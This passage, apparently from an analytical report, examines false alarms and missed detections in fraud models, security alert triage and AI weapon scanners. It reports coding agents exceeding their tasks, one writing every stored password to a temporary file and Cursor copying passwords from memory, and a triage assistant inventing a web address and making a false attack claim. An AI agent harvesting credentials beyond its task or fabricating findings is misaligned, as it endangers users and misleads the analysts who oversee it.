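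If the false alarm rate stayed the same, 5.9 times as many remote desktop connections would produce 5.9 times as many false alarms. The rate probably rose too, because many of the connections came from new places. Feldmann and colleagues measured how much traffic changed but did not count alarms, so the number of false alarms that followed can't be determined from their figures.

The researchers ran one small classifier through the lockdown. Using labelled days from late 2019, they sorted each day of 2020 into "workday-like", with traffic that peaks in the evening, or "weekend-like", with traffic that picks up from nine or ten in the morning. Until mid-March the classifier was nearly always right, except around the New Year holidays. After that, it labelled almost every day a weekend. This result was useful to the researchers, who wanted to measure the change, but a security tool that expected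 quiet weekday mornings would have made the same mistake. The change is concept drift in the strict sense, because a busy morning no longer indicated a weekend.

The measured size of a shift also depends on which features a tool records. At the Central European exchange point, Feldmann and colleagues counted VPN traffic by the port numbers that VPN software normally uses and found almost no change. Traffic to servers with "vpn" in their names, however, had more than tripled during working hours. A drift detector that monitored only the port numbers would have missed most of the move to remote work.

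For IT operations, the timing of the extra traffic mattered more than its volume. Networks usually plan for growth of about 30% a year, and much of the new traffic came in previously quiet hours. An alarm set at a fixed maximum load might therefore have stayed silent, while one trained on the usual load for each hour would probably have gone off every weekday morning. Real faults still occurred during the shift. In the first week of lockdown, gaming traffic at the Southern European exchange point fell for two days to its lowest level of the period, coinciding with an outage at a large gaming company. A team that had switched off its load alarms because of the lockdown could have missed the outage.

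By June, VPN traffic at the Central European exchange point had fallen well below its March level but was still well above February's. A tool that relearned its baseline in late March would have needed to relearn it again as people returned to their offices. Karamollahi, Williamson and Arlitt (2022) examined two years of traffic at the University of Calgary and also found strong growth in VPN and video-meeting traffic and a change in the pattern of the working day.

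### What happened to banks' models

Banks have better records of how their models performed. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports a Bank of England survey about the effects of the pandemic. The survey covered 32 UK banks in August 2020 (Central Banking, *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*). Around 35% of them, or about 11 banks, reported that Covid had harmed the performance of their models (Finextra, *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid*). The question covered machine-learning models in general and the answers are the banks' own judgements, so the survey is evidence that many banks noticed a problem, but it does not measure how many frauds their models missed.

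Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, measured the loss in performance on real online card payments from a major French bank. They trained models on three-quarters of the payments from 2018 and 2019, then tested them on the remaining quarter and on payments from 2020 and 2021. They did this separately for two countries, one with 3 million payments and the other with 20 million. One model, LightGBM, was a classifier trained with labelled frauds. The others were anomaly detectors trained only on genuine payments.

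They set each model's threshold so that it raised as many alerts as there were frauds. Missed frauds and false alarms are then equal in number, so precision, detection rate and F1 are equal too. The table gives each model's F1 score as the number of frauds found out of 1,000, with 1,000 alerts raised.

| Model | Country A, 2018–19 | Country A, 2020–21 | Country B, 2018–19 | Country B, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
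| LightGBM (classifier) | 215 | 7 | 172 | 5 |
| NPT-AD (anomaly detector) | 10 | 7 | 17 | 6 |
| ECOD (anomaly detector) | 5 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The classifier lost about 97% of its detections in both countries. The anomaly detectors lost less, but they had found so few frauds before that a bank would gain nothing by switching to them. Genuine payments had changed in these data, as well as fraud. Thimonier and colleagues explain that researchers expected anomaly detectors to cope well because, if only the fraudsters change, a good description of genuine payments should still exclude new kinds of fraud.

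In country B, the chance that the classifier scored a random fraud higher than a random genuine payment fell from 94% to 76%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. But fraud is so rare that a bank can act only on the very highest scores, where the classifier had lost almost all of its advantage. The worked example of 10,000 user-days showed the same sensitivity at high thresholds.

Covid may account for only part of the fall from 215 to 7. Fraudsters also had two years to change their methods. In addition, Thimonier and colleagues merged two datasets from the bank, one for each period. If the bank had recorded or prepared some features differently in the second dataset, the classifier would have performed worse for a reason unrelated to anyone's behaviour. The fall is large enough to make that worth checking. The researchers recommend retraining on newer payments but did not test how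 much of the loss this would recover.

A company can also cause a shift by changing its own software. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) identifies three sources of drift: fraudsters who adapt, genuine customers whose behaviour changes (for example, because of seasonal shopping or Covid), and updates to other models. If an online shop improves the model that checks logins, that model stops more of the fraudsters who used to reach the payment page. The payment model then processes a different mix of fraud from the one it was trained on, so its results may worsen even though the shop as a whole is safer.

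### Alerts caused by employees' AI tools

Employees are now giving AI agents access to their computers. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts related to AI rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. The trade site published the article under its own name, but the text had appeared in August, under the same title, on the website of Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage. Intezer credits it to Fishbein (2026).

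Fishbein counted about 73,000 AI-related alerts among 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers, or 0.43%. She does not give the number of customers or their industries, and Intezer took on new ones during the count, which could account for some of the growth. The post describes the 685% rise over four months in one place as growth in the share of alerts and in another as growth in their number. Only the number would rise simply because Intezer had more customers. The post also mentions 18-fold growth in six months, and volumes "doubling and tripling month over month". The 685% rise averages 67% a month and the 18-fold growth averages 62%, both short of doubling. The upward trend is believable, but other companies should not plan around the exact rate.

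The 94.1% refers to legitimate activity that set off a detection. Examples make the figure plausible:

- The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program triggered alerts for ransomware at several customers.
- A script that OpenAI's Codex agent ran looked for a free port on the developer's own machine, and a detection classed it as a possible reverse shell, a connection that lets an intruder control a computer from outside.
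- At one customer, an agent that was setting up a developer's workspace used an ordinary Windows program, Expand.exe. This single detection produced 55% of all the AI-related alerts that Intezer's system rated critical.

Security firms wrote many of these detections before coding agents existed, when an intruder was a likely explanation for a computer copying stored passwords without its owner's knowledge. Today the owner may have asked an agent to fix a bug, and the agent may have decided that it needed the passwords. The same log entry is now weaker evidence of an attack.

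Another 5.8% of the alerts, or about 4,200, concerned unsafe use with no attacker involved. One agent wrote every password stored on a Mac to a temporary file to get a single login token. Another program opened a tunnel from an employee's computer to the public internet. The most common problem was agents set to act without asking the user's permission. Fishbein recommends adjusting the old detections so that ordinary agent activity no longer triggers them. But she also reports that agents running without permission checks are the largest source of false alarms, and that attackers have already used such an agent to run malicious code. If a team suppresses alerts about these agents, it will also suppress alerts about attacks that use them.

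About 15 of the alerts (0.02%) were real attacks, and Fishbein attributes none of them to a customer's own agent. The confirmed attacks she describes are emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, such as a fake invitation to an OpenAI event, and have little to do with how employees use AI. In the same part of the post, she describes how the programming tool Cursor copied passwords from a computer's memory, probably while trying to solve a technical problem. This case could equally belong under unsafe use, so the boundary between the categories depends on judgement.

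Intezer's system rated 79.8% of the alerts benign but closed 81.7% without showing them to an analyst. It therefore closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, about 1,400, despite rating them suspicious or malicious. Fishbein's later review classed 94.1% as noise, so the system had rated at least 14.3% of the alerts, about 10,400, as more dangerous than they were. It escalated only 5.4% of the alerts to a person and marked the others it had not closed for follow-up.

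Counting alerts also misses less visible uses of AI. Employees paste company documents into chatbots and let AI services connect to their work accounts, and Fishbein notes that this rarely triggers an alert on a computer. The 5.8% is a share of detected activity only, so it gives little indication of how much risky use there was.

### An AI assistant in a university's security centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that leaves the decision to analysts, unlike Intezer's system, which handles most alerts without them. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's security operations centre for about 14 months and built the assistant from what they learned there. It searches the logs, looks up internet addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It can read data but can't change anything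 in the university's systems.

In the final months, experienced analysts could choose to use the assistant on live tickets. Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six of them used it on 108 tickets, and three of the six handled 100 of these. Hardly anyone used it at first. Use grew after the researchers added screenshots of each lookup, which let analysts check a result without repeating the search, and over the last four weeks the assistant processed 48% of the centre's tickets. A screenshot shows what a lookup returned, but not whether the assistant looked in the right place. Looking in the wrong place caused many of the missed attacks in the alert experiment by Tsegai and colleagues.

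Analysts reused some or all of the draft text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with the assistant's verdict in 67% of cases. The table compares the analysts' verdicts with the assistant's. Some cells are calculated from the totals that Banstola and colleagues report.

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
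| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one detection for a tunnelling service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels. The assistant had no data on how common this was, so its caution was reasonable. But the analysts' knowledge can become outdated. If an intruder or an employee's AI agent opened the next tunnel, the alert would look the same, and an analyst would have the same reason to close it.

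#### The seven opposite verdicts

On seven tickets, the assistant labelled the activity malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. Banstola and colleagues call only one of these a clear error by the assistant. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such sites, so the alert included a link to an example of that malware as background. The assistant treated the example as something found on the computer, although its search had found no matching activity there.

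The researchers describe the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an internet address with a clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack. In four of those, the university's firewall had already blocked the traffic. The addresses belonged to large cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. The assistant gave more weight to the match, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because nothing had got through.

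Both verdicts on blocked traffic can be correct, because "malicious" can describe what the sender intended or what happened to the university. A blocked attack can be hostile in intent and still do no harm. The choice of meaning considerably changes the assistant's measured accuracy. If the analysts were right about all seven tickets, 22 of the assistant's 30 verdicts of "malicious" were correct, or 73%. If the assistant was right about the six judgement calls, 28 were correct, or 93%.

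An address's clean reputation is also weak evidence, since anyone can rent a computer from a cloud provider and attack from its address. The tickets don't show whether the same sender tried again from another address that the firewall didn't block. To settle the six cases, someone would have to examine the traffic's content and search for related attempts over the following days. Banstola and colleagues suggest that independent analysts could repeat some of the tickets. Without this, the study can't measure the accuracy of the analysts or the assistant, because the analysts read the assistant's reasoning before deciding.

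The 38 tickets in the first row of the table deserve at least as much attention, because analysts never overturned a benign verdict. The assistant may have been right every time, especially if these were the easy tickets. But in Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "non-malicious" verdict were much more likely to miss the attack than those who saw no verdict. The researchers who studied the tickets believe their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, and the analysts did correct malicious verdicts and catch an invented web address in one draft. But this evidence only covers claims that something was wrong, and when an analyst accepts a false "benign" verdict, there is no disagreement to count.

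#### How much time the assistant saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30–50% of their time per ticket. Their median times with the assistant were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. The times without it are the analysts' own estimates, such as "10 to 20 minutes", and the analysts chose which tickets to give it. The third analyst's median was within the 20 to 30 minutes he or she had estimated for complex tickets, and much longer than the 8 minutes estimated for routine ones.

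In an earlier pilot by the same team, described in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked through eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant. They report an average time saving of about 40%, but their times for individual tickets show that the saving depended on the order. The assistant cut the total time by 56% when they worked by hand first, compared with only 4% when they used the assistant first, because they then already knew the answer when they repeated the ticket by hand.

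A fairer comparison uses only the first attempt at each ticket. These attempts took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the assistant, or 37% less. Each average covers only four tickets, so one difficult case could change the result a lot, and the people who measured the times had also built the tool. The pilot also produced a false alarm like those described earlier. The assistant reported an attack on a database because an image file had the word "Reverse" in its name, and withdrew the claim after a researcher told it to examine the traffic.

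### Counting attacks that nobody noticed

A bank can calculate how many frauds its model missed because cardholders usually report payments they did not make. A security operations centre (SOC) has no comparable source of reports, so records of tools in use measure false alarms far better than missed attacks.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou cite AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions which alerts to suppress. It reduced the workload in a working SOC by more than 60%, but that figure would be the same even if some of the suppressed alerts had been real attacks.

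Intezer's data illustrate how much checking it would take to find out. Its system closed about 59,600 AI-related alerts automatically. Suppose 15 real attacks were among them, as many as Fishbein found in the whole set. If somebody rechecks n of these alerts at random, the chance of finding none of the 15 is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{59{,}600}\right)^{15}$$

A team that rechecked 1,000 alerts would have a 78% chance of missing all 15 attacks. To cut that chance to 5%, it would have to recheck about 11,000 alerts without misjudging any. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one analyst.

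## Weapon detection in transit, schools and public buildings

Missed weapons are as hard to count as missed intrusions, because a gun that passes a scanner unnoticed is recorded only if someone later finds or uses it. False alarms here can bring armed police to a school, which is more serious than wasting an analyst's time.

### What the detectors measure

Camera systems such as Omnilert's and ZeroEyes' use a building's existing security cameras. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) explains that the software labels each object in a video frame, for example as a person, a dog or a possible gun. It sends images of possible guns to people, who confirm or reject them. The classifier cannot detect a gun in a bag or under a coat because the camera does not show it. A ZeroEyes executive acknowledges in FOX 2 Detroit's *Metro Detroit schools implement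 AI gun detection system to better protect students* that the company's system detects only brandished weapons.

Walk-through scanners look for concealed weapons. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes Evolv's Express scanner as detecting the size, shape and composition of objects. Guards get its alerts on a tablet and search the person flagged.

The data these classifiers receive differs from building to building. Students carry laptops, binders and metal water bottles, which few baseball fans bring to a stadium. A camera near the ceiling records a pistol from a different angle than a camera at eye level. A distant gun takes up only a few pixels, and in a crowd other people's bodies hide hands. A phone or a snack can also resemble a pistol when someone holds it out in both hands.

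### The same scanner in a subway, a hospital and schools

New York City tested Evolv scanners at a Bronx hospital in 2022 and in the subway in the summer of 2024. The subway figures come from a police statement reported in ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The news site Hell Gate obtained the hospital figures through a public records request, according to techyes' *Evolv technologies ai gun scanners nyc subway*. Baltimore's city schools gave their figures to a council committee, as CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports.

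| Site | Scans | Share that raised an alert | Weapons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway, 30 days | 2,749 | 4.7% | 12 knives, no guns |
| Bronx hospital, seven months | 194,000 | 26% | 295 on civilians |
| 27 Baltimore city high schools, part of 2025–26 | 14,000 each morning | About 30% | One BB gun |

In Baltimore, a 30% alert rate means about 4,200 alerts every morning, nearly all of them for laptops, cans and drink containers. The sites may have used different sensitivity settings, so differences in what people carry may not explain the whole gap between the subway and the schools.

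At the hospital, 85% of the alerts were false, a figure that amNY's *AI-powered subway weapons scanners found no guns during summer pilot program* also reports. Police officers triggered most of the true alerts. Precision was therefore 15% if detecting an officer's own gun counts as a success, but about 0.6% if only weapons found on civilians count.

### Why finding no guns says so little

In the subway, the scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives. The police divided 118 by all 2,749 scans and reported a rate of 4.29%. Leaving out the 12 people with knives gives a false alarm rate of 118/2,737, or 4.31%. Knives accounted for 12 of the 130 alerts, a precision of about 9%. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry, and if all 12 were permitted tools, precision was zero.

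These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the scanned riders carried a weapon. Suppose a share q of the scanned riders had a gun and the scanner catches a share D of guns. The chance of finding none in 2,749 scans is

$$(1-qD)^{2749}$$

If one rider in 10,000 was armed, a perfect scanner would have a 76% chance of finding no guns. A scanner that misses half of all guns would have an 87% chance of finding none, and one that detects nothing would always find none. Finding no guns is therefore almost equally consistent with all three scanners. It would be more informative if one rider in 1,000 was armed, because a perfect scanner would then have only a 6% chance of finding none.

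The riders who walked through the scanners were probably not typical either. ABC News' *New York City turns to AI-powered scanners* notes that police asked only a fraction of riders to do so, and that anyone with a gun could walk to another entrance or a nearby station. The police did not say how many riders refused.

City Hall argued that the scanners had deterred people from bringing guns, and the police added that no shootings had occurred at the pilot stations. Baltimore's school officials also attribute their low count to deterrence. They may be right, but the counts would also be low if few people had been armed in the first place or if the scanners had missed the guns. The lack of shootings is also weak evidence, because the whole subway had five killings in 2023 and the pilot covered 20 of its 472 stations for a month.

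The trial was also very small. One scanner could have done all 2,749 scans in 46 minutes at Evolv's advertised maximum of 3,600 people an hour. Up to 300,000 riders a day use the Fulton Center station, where the mayor announced the trial. Scanning them all would produce almost 13,000 false alarms a day at the trial's false alarm rate. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun and the scanners caught every one, there would also be 30 correct alarms. Evolv did not respond to ABC News about the results, but its chief executive had already said that subways were "not a great use-case" for the scanners.

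### The case against Evolv

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of deceiving customers about what its scanners could do. Evolv had advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states used the scanners.

The complaint centres on the sensitivity setting of Evolv's scanners. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past the scanners at a school and stabbed another student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 students has to search about 500 of them every morning, which removes most of the advantage over a metal detector. Evolv advised schools to add conveyor belts so staff could divert harmless items by hand.

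Truth in Advertising, a consumer organisation, cites a private report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security in which Evolv's scanner missed large knives 42% of the time and certain pistols 8% of the time. Evolv advertised the center's work as fully independent. According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Evolv had helped to design the experiment and worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report. The true detection rates may therefore have been lower, though the product has changed since the test.

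Evolv settled with the FTC under an order that forbids unsupported claims about accuracy and let certain school customers cancel their contracts. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) records that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court tested the evidence. Evolv maintained that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology, according to PYMNTS's *FTC*. The case concerned advertising, but the FTC alleged that the advertising was misleading because the scanners missed weapons and flagged water bottles.

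### A gun that the cameras did not flag

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but raised no alert about his pistol.

The district and Omnilert gave different reasons why the system missed the gun. A district spokesperson said the shooter was too far from the camera, as Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reported the next day. Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible, according to ABC 17 News. A closer camera or a better classifier might have caught the gun if distance was the problem, but if the student kept it out of view until he fired, no image classifier could have warned anyone beforehand.

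Omnilert later told Undark that the student had not brandished the weapon in view of any camera running its software, and recommended switching the software on for all eligible cameras. A survivor has sued the company. In its reply, reported by WPLN, Omnilert blames the district's choice of cameras and says the same camera flagged police officers who drew their guns afterwards. Those detections are good evidence that the software was working that day, but weaker evidence that it could have detected the student's pistol, because officers responding to a shooting probably hold their guns in plain view and may have stood closer to the camera.

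A maker can reasonably exclude hidden guns when it tests its classifier, but a school needs to know what share of armed attackers the whole installation would flag. Nashville Scene reported that Antioch High School later arranged to pilot Evolv scanners. The scanners can detect concealed weapons, but only on people who pass through them.

### A snack bag taken for a gun

In October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Omnilert's software classified his Doritos bag as a gun.

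| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert for human review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a school safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer |
| 7:21 | Police send patrol cars |
| 7:23 | Officers arrive |

The first three entries follow the district's timeline, published in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*. The last two come from *Police drew guns on teens eating Doritos* (Winer, 2026), a post on a web agency's blog. The blog is a weak source, but its times fit the students' later complaint, which puts the cancellation more than ten minutes before the police arrived.

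Human reviewers caught the error within two minutes. Under the district's procedure, the reviewers call the police only if they confirm an alert, while principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations for information. A district spokesperson acknowledged in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* that the principal did not know about the cancellation. The principal contacted the school's officer directly, which bypassed the reviewers and restarted the response.

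One of the people who cancelled the alert worked with the police department, so the police had a chance to stop the response. But the responding officers had not seen the cancellation, according to the complaint summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). The complaint describes eight officers, several with guns drawn, handcuffing and searching Allen and three friends. In November 2026 the four sued the district, the police, the principal and Omnilert, among others. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the police have defended their response.

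Omnilert attributed the misclassification to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. All three vary between cameras and from hour to hour. The district has about 7,000 cameras, so even one such error per camera per year would produce about 19 alerts a day for review.

Spokespeople for the company and the district said that the technology was working, The Baltimore Banner reported. This is fair to say of the review, which is meant to remove false alarms. But the notification sent to the principal was also part of the system, and without it she would have had nothing to report. District officials said that staff needed retraining. The district could also withhold notifications until the reviewers have decided. However, the review at Kenwood took longer than the whole shooting in Nashville, and in a real attack staff would be warned a minute or two later.

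### What operators reported in 2026

Makers and school districts mostly publish the number of weapons found. ZeroEyes said in November 2026 that it had sent clients about 4,000 alerts that year, and that more than 160 had led police to apprehend someone (KTNV, *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*). That is about 4% of alerts, even though the company's staff review images before alerting anyone. The share of alerts that were correct may be higher, because some people with guns may carry them lawfully or leave before the police arrive. That share also depends on what counts as a gun, because ZeroEyes includes replicas in the more than 1,000 "fake and real" guns it told Undark it had identified.

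Gwinnett County in Georgia, which has Evolv scanners in every middle and high school, reported two handguns and 57 knives on its campuses during part of the 2025–26 school year. Both guns belonged to parents who had brought them by accident, according to WSB-TV's *Gwinnett County completes weapons detector rollout in middle and high schools* (2026). The report doesn't separate weapons the scanners found from those staff found in other ways, or give the number of false alarms. Chicago's transit authority announced that it would expand its use of cameras to detect guns after what its security chief called "really good results", but CBS News' *CTA planning to expand AI gun detection technology* (2026) contains no figures for those results.

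A Pennsylvania high school had agreed to help train Wi-AI, a newer detector that uses Wi-Fi. The school switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Training a detector where it will be used is a sensible response to distribution shift, but students and staff have to put up with false alarms during the training.

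### Covert tests of people and scanners

US airports have a better source of evidence on missed weapons, because government testers try to carry banned items through checkpoints. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams had got mock explosives or weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests, a miss rate of 96%. In one test, a metal detector went off, but the screener who patted the tester down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% for another round of tests in 2017.

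These results are far worse than Evolv's 42% miss rate for large knives, but the comparison is unfair to the screeners. The airport testers hid their items deliberately, and the results reflect machines and procedures as well as the screeners' attention. Screeners also almost never encounter a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Still, replacing a scanner with guards would not necessarily reduce the number of missed weapons.

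In a 2024 pilot, Los Angeles' transit agency found no weapons on passengers, but its scanners detected officers' service weapons with "100% accuracy", according to the press release *Metro Board Approves Hahn Motion to Expand Weapons Detection Pilot Program*. Officers usually wear a full-size pistol on the belt, which is probably easier to detect than a small one in a bag beside a laptop. In the next phase, from April to August 2025, screening at four stations found one unloaded gun on a passenger, the Santa Monica Daily Press reported.

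A school district could test its scanners by sending staff through them with hidden test knives, unannounced, on ordinary mornings. If the scanners caught all 30 knives in such a test, the district could be 95% confident that the detection rate was above 90% for that type of knife, carried that way, through those doors.

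## What security staff report in interviews and surveys

Researchers can hide test knives to measure how many weapons a scanner misses, but they have to ask staff to learn why a guard stops taking its alarms seriously. Most of the published interviews are with analysts in security operations centres (SOCs). The best-known answer comes from a lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives."

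### What the analyst meant by 99%

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) took the title of *99% False Positives* from that remark. They surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in the UK. They reached the staff through senior managers, and some organisations reviewed the survey questions before passing them on.

The figure is one person's estimate. In the survey, one respondent said that 1 investigated alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The figure is also weak evidence about tools that learn, because only two of the 20 respondents used any. Most used intrusion detectors, and the interviewees' complaints about these were mainly about hand-written patterns, or signatures. One interviewee expected many false alarms from machine learning because it would learn what is normal, but "humans aren't exactly going to be normal and do the same stuff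 every day".

Many of the alarms that analysts called false positives were correct detections of harmless behaviour, which Alahmadi and colleagues call benign triggers. Microsoft's "benign true positive" is much the same idea. Interviewees gave these examples:

- A rule correctly identified outdated versions of Java, but many companies knowingly ran them.
- A team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about it.
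- A customer's computers were sending a lot of data to another company, which the customer had recently bought.
- A customer's network went quiet on Fridays because its staff had a different working week.

An analyst can't recognise the purchase or the working week from the logs alone. A better classifier trained on the same logs would not help much, but a list of planned changes might. The Java alerts need a different remedy because an attacker could still exploit the old versions, even though the company has accepted the risk.

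Some alarms are hard to place in either category. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale triggered an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The text matched the rule exactly, but nobody had sent a command.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. This is plausible, but nobody counted them, and the analyst who gave the figure worked at a different centre from the person who said that benign triggers were very common. In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, which the question defined as detections when there "was not actually a security event". This doesn't establish how many were benign triggers, because respondents had to decide for themselves whether an outdated copy of Java counted as a security event.

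Differences in definition may also explain a contradiction with an earlier study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019). According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the interviewees in that study did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who think of harmless detections as noise might leave them out when asked about false positives. Kokulu and colleagues also found that managers and analysts disagreed about problems in their SOCs, so the answer may depend on which group a researcher asks.

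Staff also have incentives to pass on too many alerts or too few. Interviewees at companies that monitor other firms' networks described analysts who passed on anything suspicious because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. Analysts whose managers count closed tickets have an incentive to close alerts instead.

### Buyers who notice false alarms more than missed attacks

*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) deals more directly with machine-learning tools. It is based on interviews with 18 practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022, 14 of whom had used or designed such tools. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts, so the study reflects the views of people who buy and build tools at least as much as those of people who read alerts.

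Participants valued machine learning for finding patterns too complex to write as rules, but said it raised more false alarms. They would discard a tool for too many false alarms, but not for missing attacks. Some expected their other tools to catch what one tool missed, and others pointed out that every tool misses something.

Customers who think this way reward vendors for setting high thresholds. As in the earlier example of 10,000 user-days, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. A customer would notice the drop in false alarms within a day but might never notice the additional missed attacks. Relying on other tools is reasonable only if they miss different attacks, but the alert-triage agents described earlier often missed the same ones.

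The interviews also cover drift. One manager estimated that even a good analyst's rule lasts 30 to 90 days before it needs replacing, and that a machine-learning model lasts 90 days to six months. An engineer explained that a team can correct a rule by adding a clause, but has to collect many examples of an unusual case before it can retrain a model. If one department has just adopted a new program, those examples may not exist yet. The lifetimes are one manager's estimates, so they are better evidence that practitioners expect frequent updates than of how often a tool needs them.

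Only four of the 18 mentioned resistance to deliberate evasion as important when choosing a tool, although an insider who knows the controls may well try to evade them.

### Correct decisions with poor explanations

Both sets of interviews predate the language-model agents that now triage alerts. In a newer field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own centre and asked them to decide whether each one indicated a security problem and explain why. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification.

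The 83% comes from only 12 people at one centre, so it may not apply elsewhere. The gap between analysts' decisions and their explanations is still a reason to be cautious about every interview in this section, because analysts may be wrong about how they recognise a harmless alert. The gap also makes local knowledge harder to put into software. The university assistant that Banstola and colleagues built could take account of students' tunnels if somebody wrote down how common they were, but it could not use a judgement that an analyst can't put into words.

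### What insider-risk managers expect from colleagues

People who run insider-risk programmes are more sceptical of software than the SOC staff. In *Managing insider risk ‘entities’ as the route to security convergence*, Kennedy (2025) interviewed 14 practitioners with between 5 and 45 years' experience, mainly about practice in the UK. All of them said that technology alone was a limited answer to insider risk, and that security teams would probably not be the first to notice a problem. Colleagues and line managers were better placed, because disaffection and stress may not appear in a log. One participant complained that monitoring tools report outgoing data only after it has left.

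Information about staff often stays in separate departments. Participants said that personnel departments run disciplinary investigations without telling the security team, and eleven said that other departments generally don't cooperate well on this work. The term "insider threat" may be part of the reason, because it makes employees feel spied on. Several participants wanted to present the work as staff welfare instead.

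The agreement among the 14 participants is weaker evidence than it looks. Kennedy found participants through other participants, and all of them had to work in personnel security, a profession that focuses on people. He recorded their expectations and did not tally how past insiders were discovered.

Managers' suspicions also have a base-rate problem. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, 5 of whom are stealing, and managers report 4 of the thieves along with 2% of everyone else. The security team then receives about 204 names, 4 of which belong to thieves. This precision of 2% is no better than a mediocre detector's, and each false report puts an innocent colleague under investigation. Managers' reports would be more useful combined with other evidence, which is close to what the participants recommended. They all saw value in using AI to find patterns across an organisation's records, though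 they thought an AI system could itself become an insider.

### Nine in ten organisations

Vendors' surveys have far more respondents. Gurucul's *IRM Consortium Data Shows AI-Analyst Automation Delivers 83% ROI* (2026) reports a survey of more than 700 IT and security professionals, 90% of whom said their organisation had had at least one insider incident in the past year. Gurucul sells software for detecting insider threats, and the headline advertises the return on one of its products.

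The 90% depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Deloitte's *Insider risk management in Canada* (2025), from a smaller survey, includes accidents such as sending sensitive information to the wrong person. If each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident among n employees is

$$1-0.999^{n}$$

This is about 10% for a firm with 100 employees and 99% for one with 5,000. By this definition, a survey of large firms would find incidents at almost every one, even if none of them employed a thief. Gurucul's announcement doesn't give its definition.

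Recruitment can change the result as much as the definition can. People whose firm has just had an incident are probably more willing to answer questions about insiders. If 75% of organisations had had an incident and were three times as likely to respond as the rest, 90% of respondents would report one. A larger sample would not correct this. Gurucul doesn't explain in its announcement how it recruited respondents either.

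Deloitte's figure of 73% came from a survey of 32 Canadian organisations. Even with a random sample, so few respondents would give a margin of error of at least 15 points, so the two results may not reflect a real difference. Only 21 organisations answered the questions about controls, and the percentages for types of incident are consistent with a total of 17 respondents. In the answers about types of incident, 76% reported theft of personal information, which is more than the 73% that reported any incident in the past year. Different organisations may have answered the two questions, or some may have counted older thefts.

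Gurucul also presents some results in ways that favour its product:

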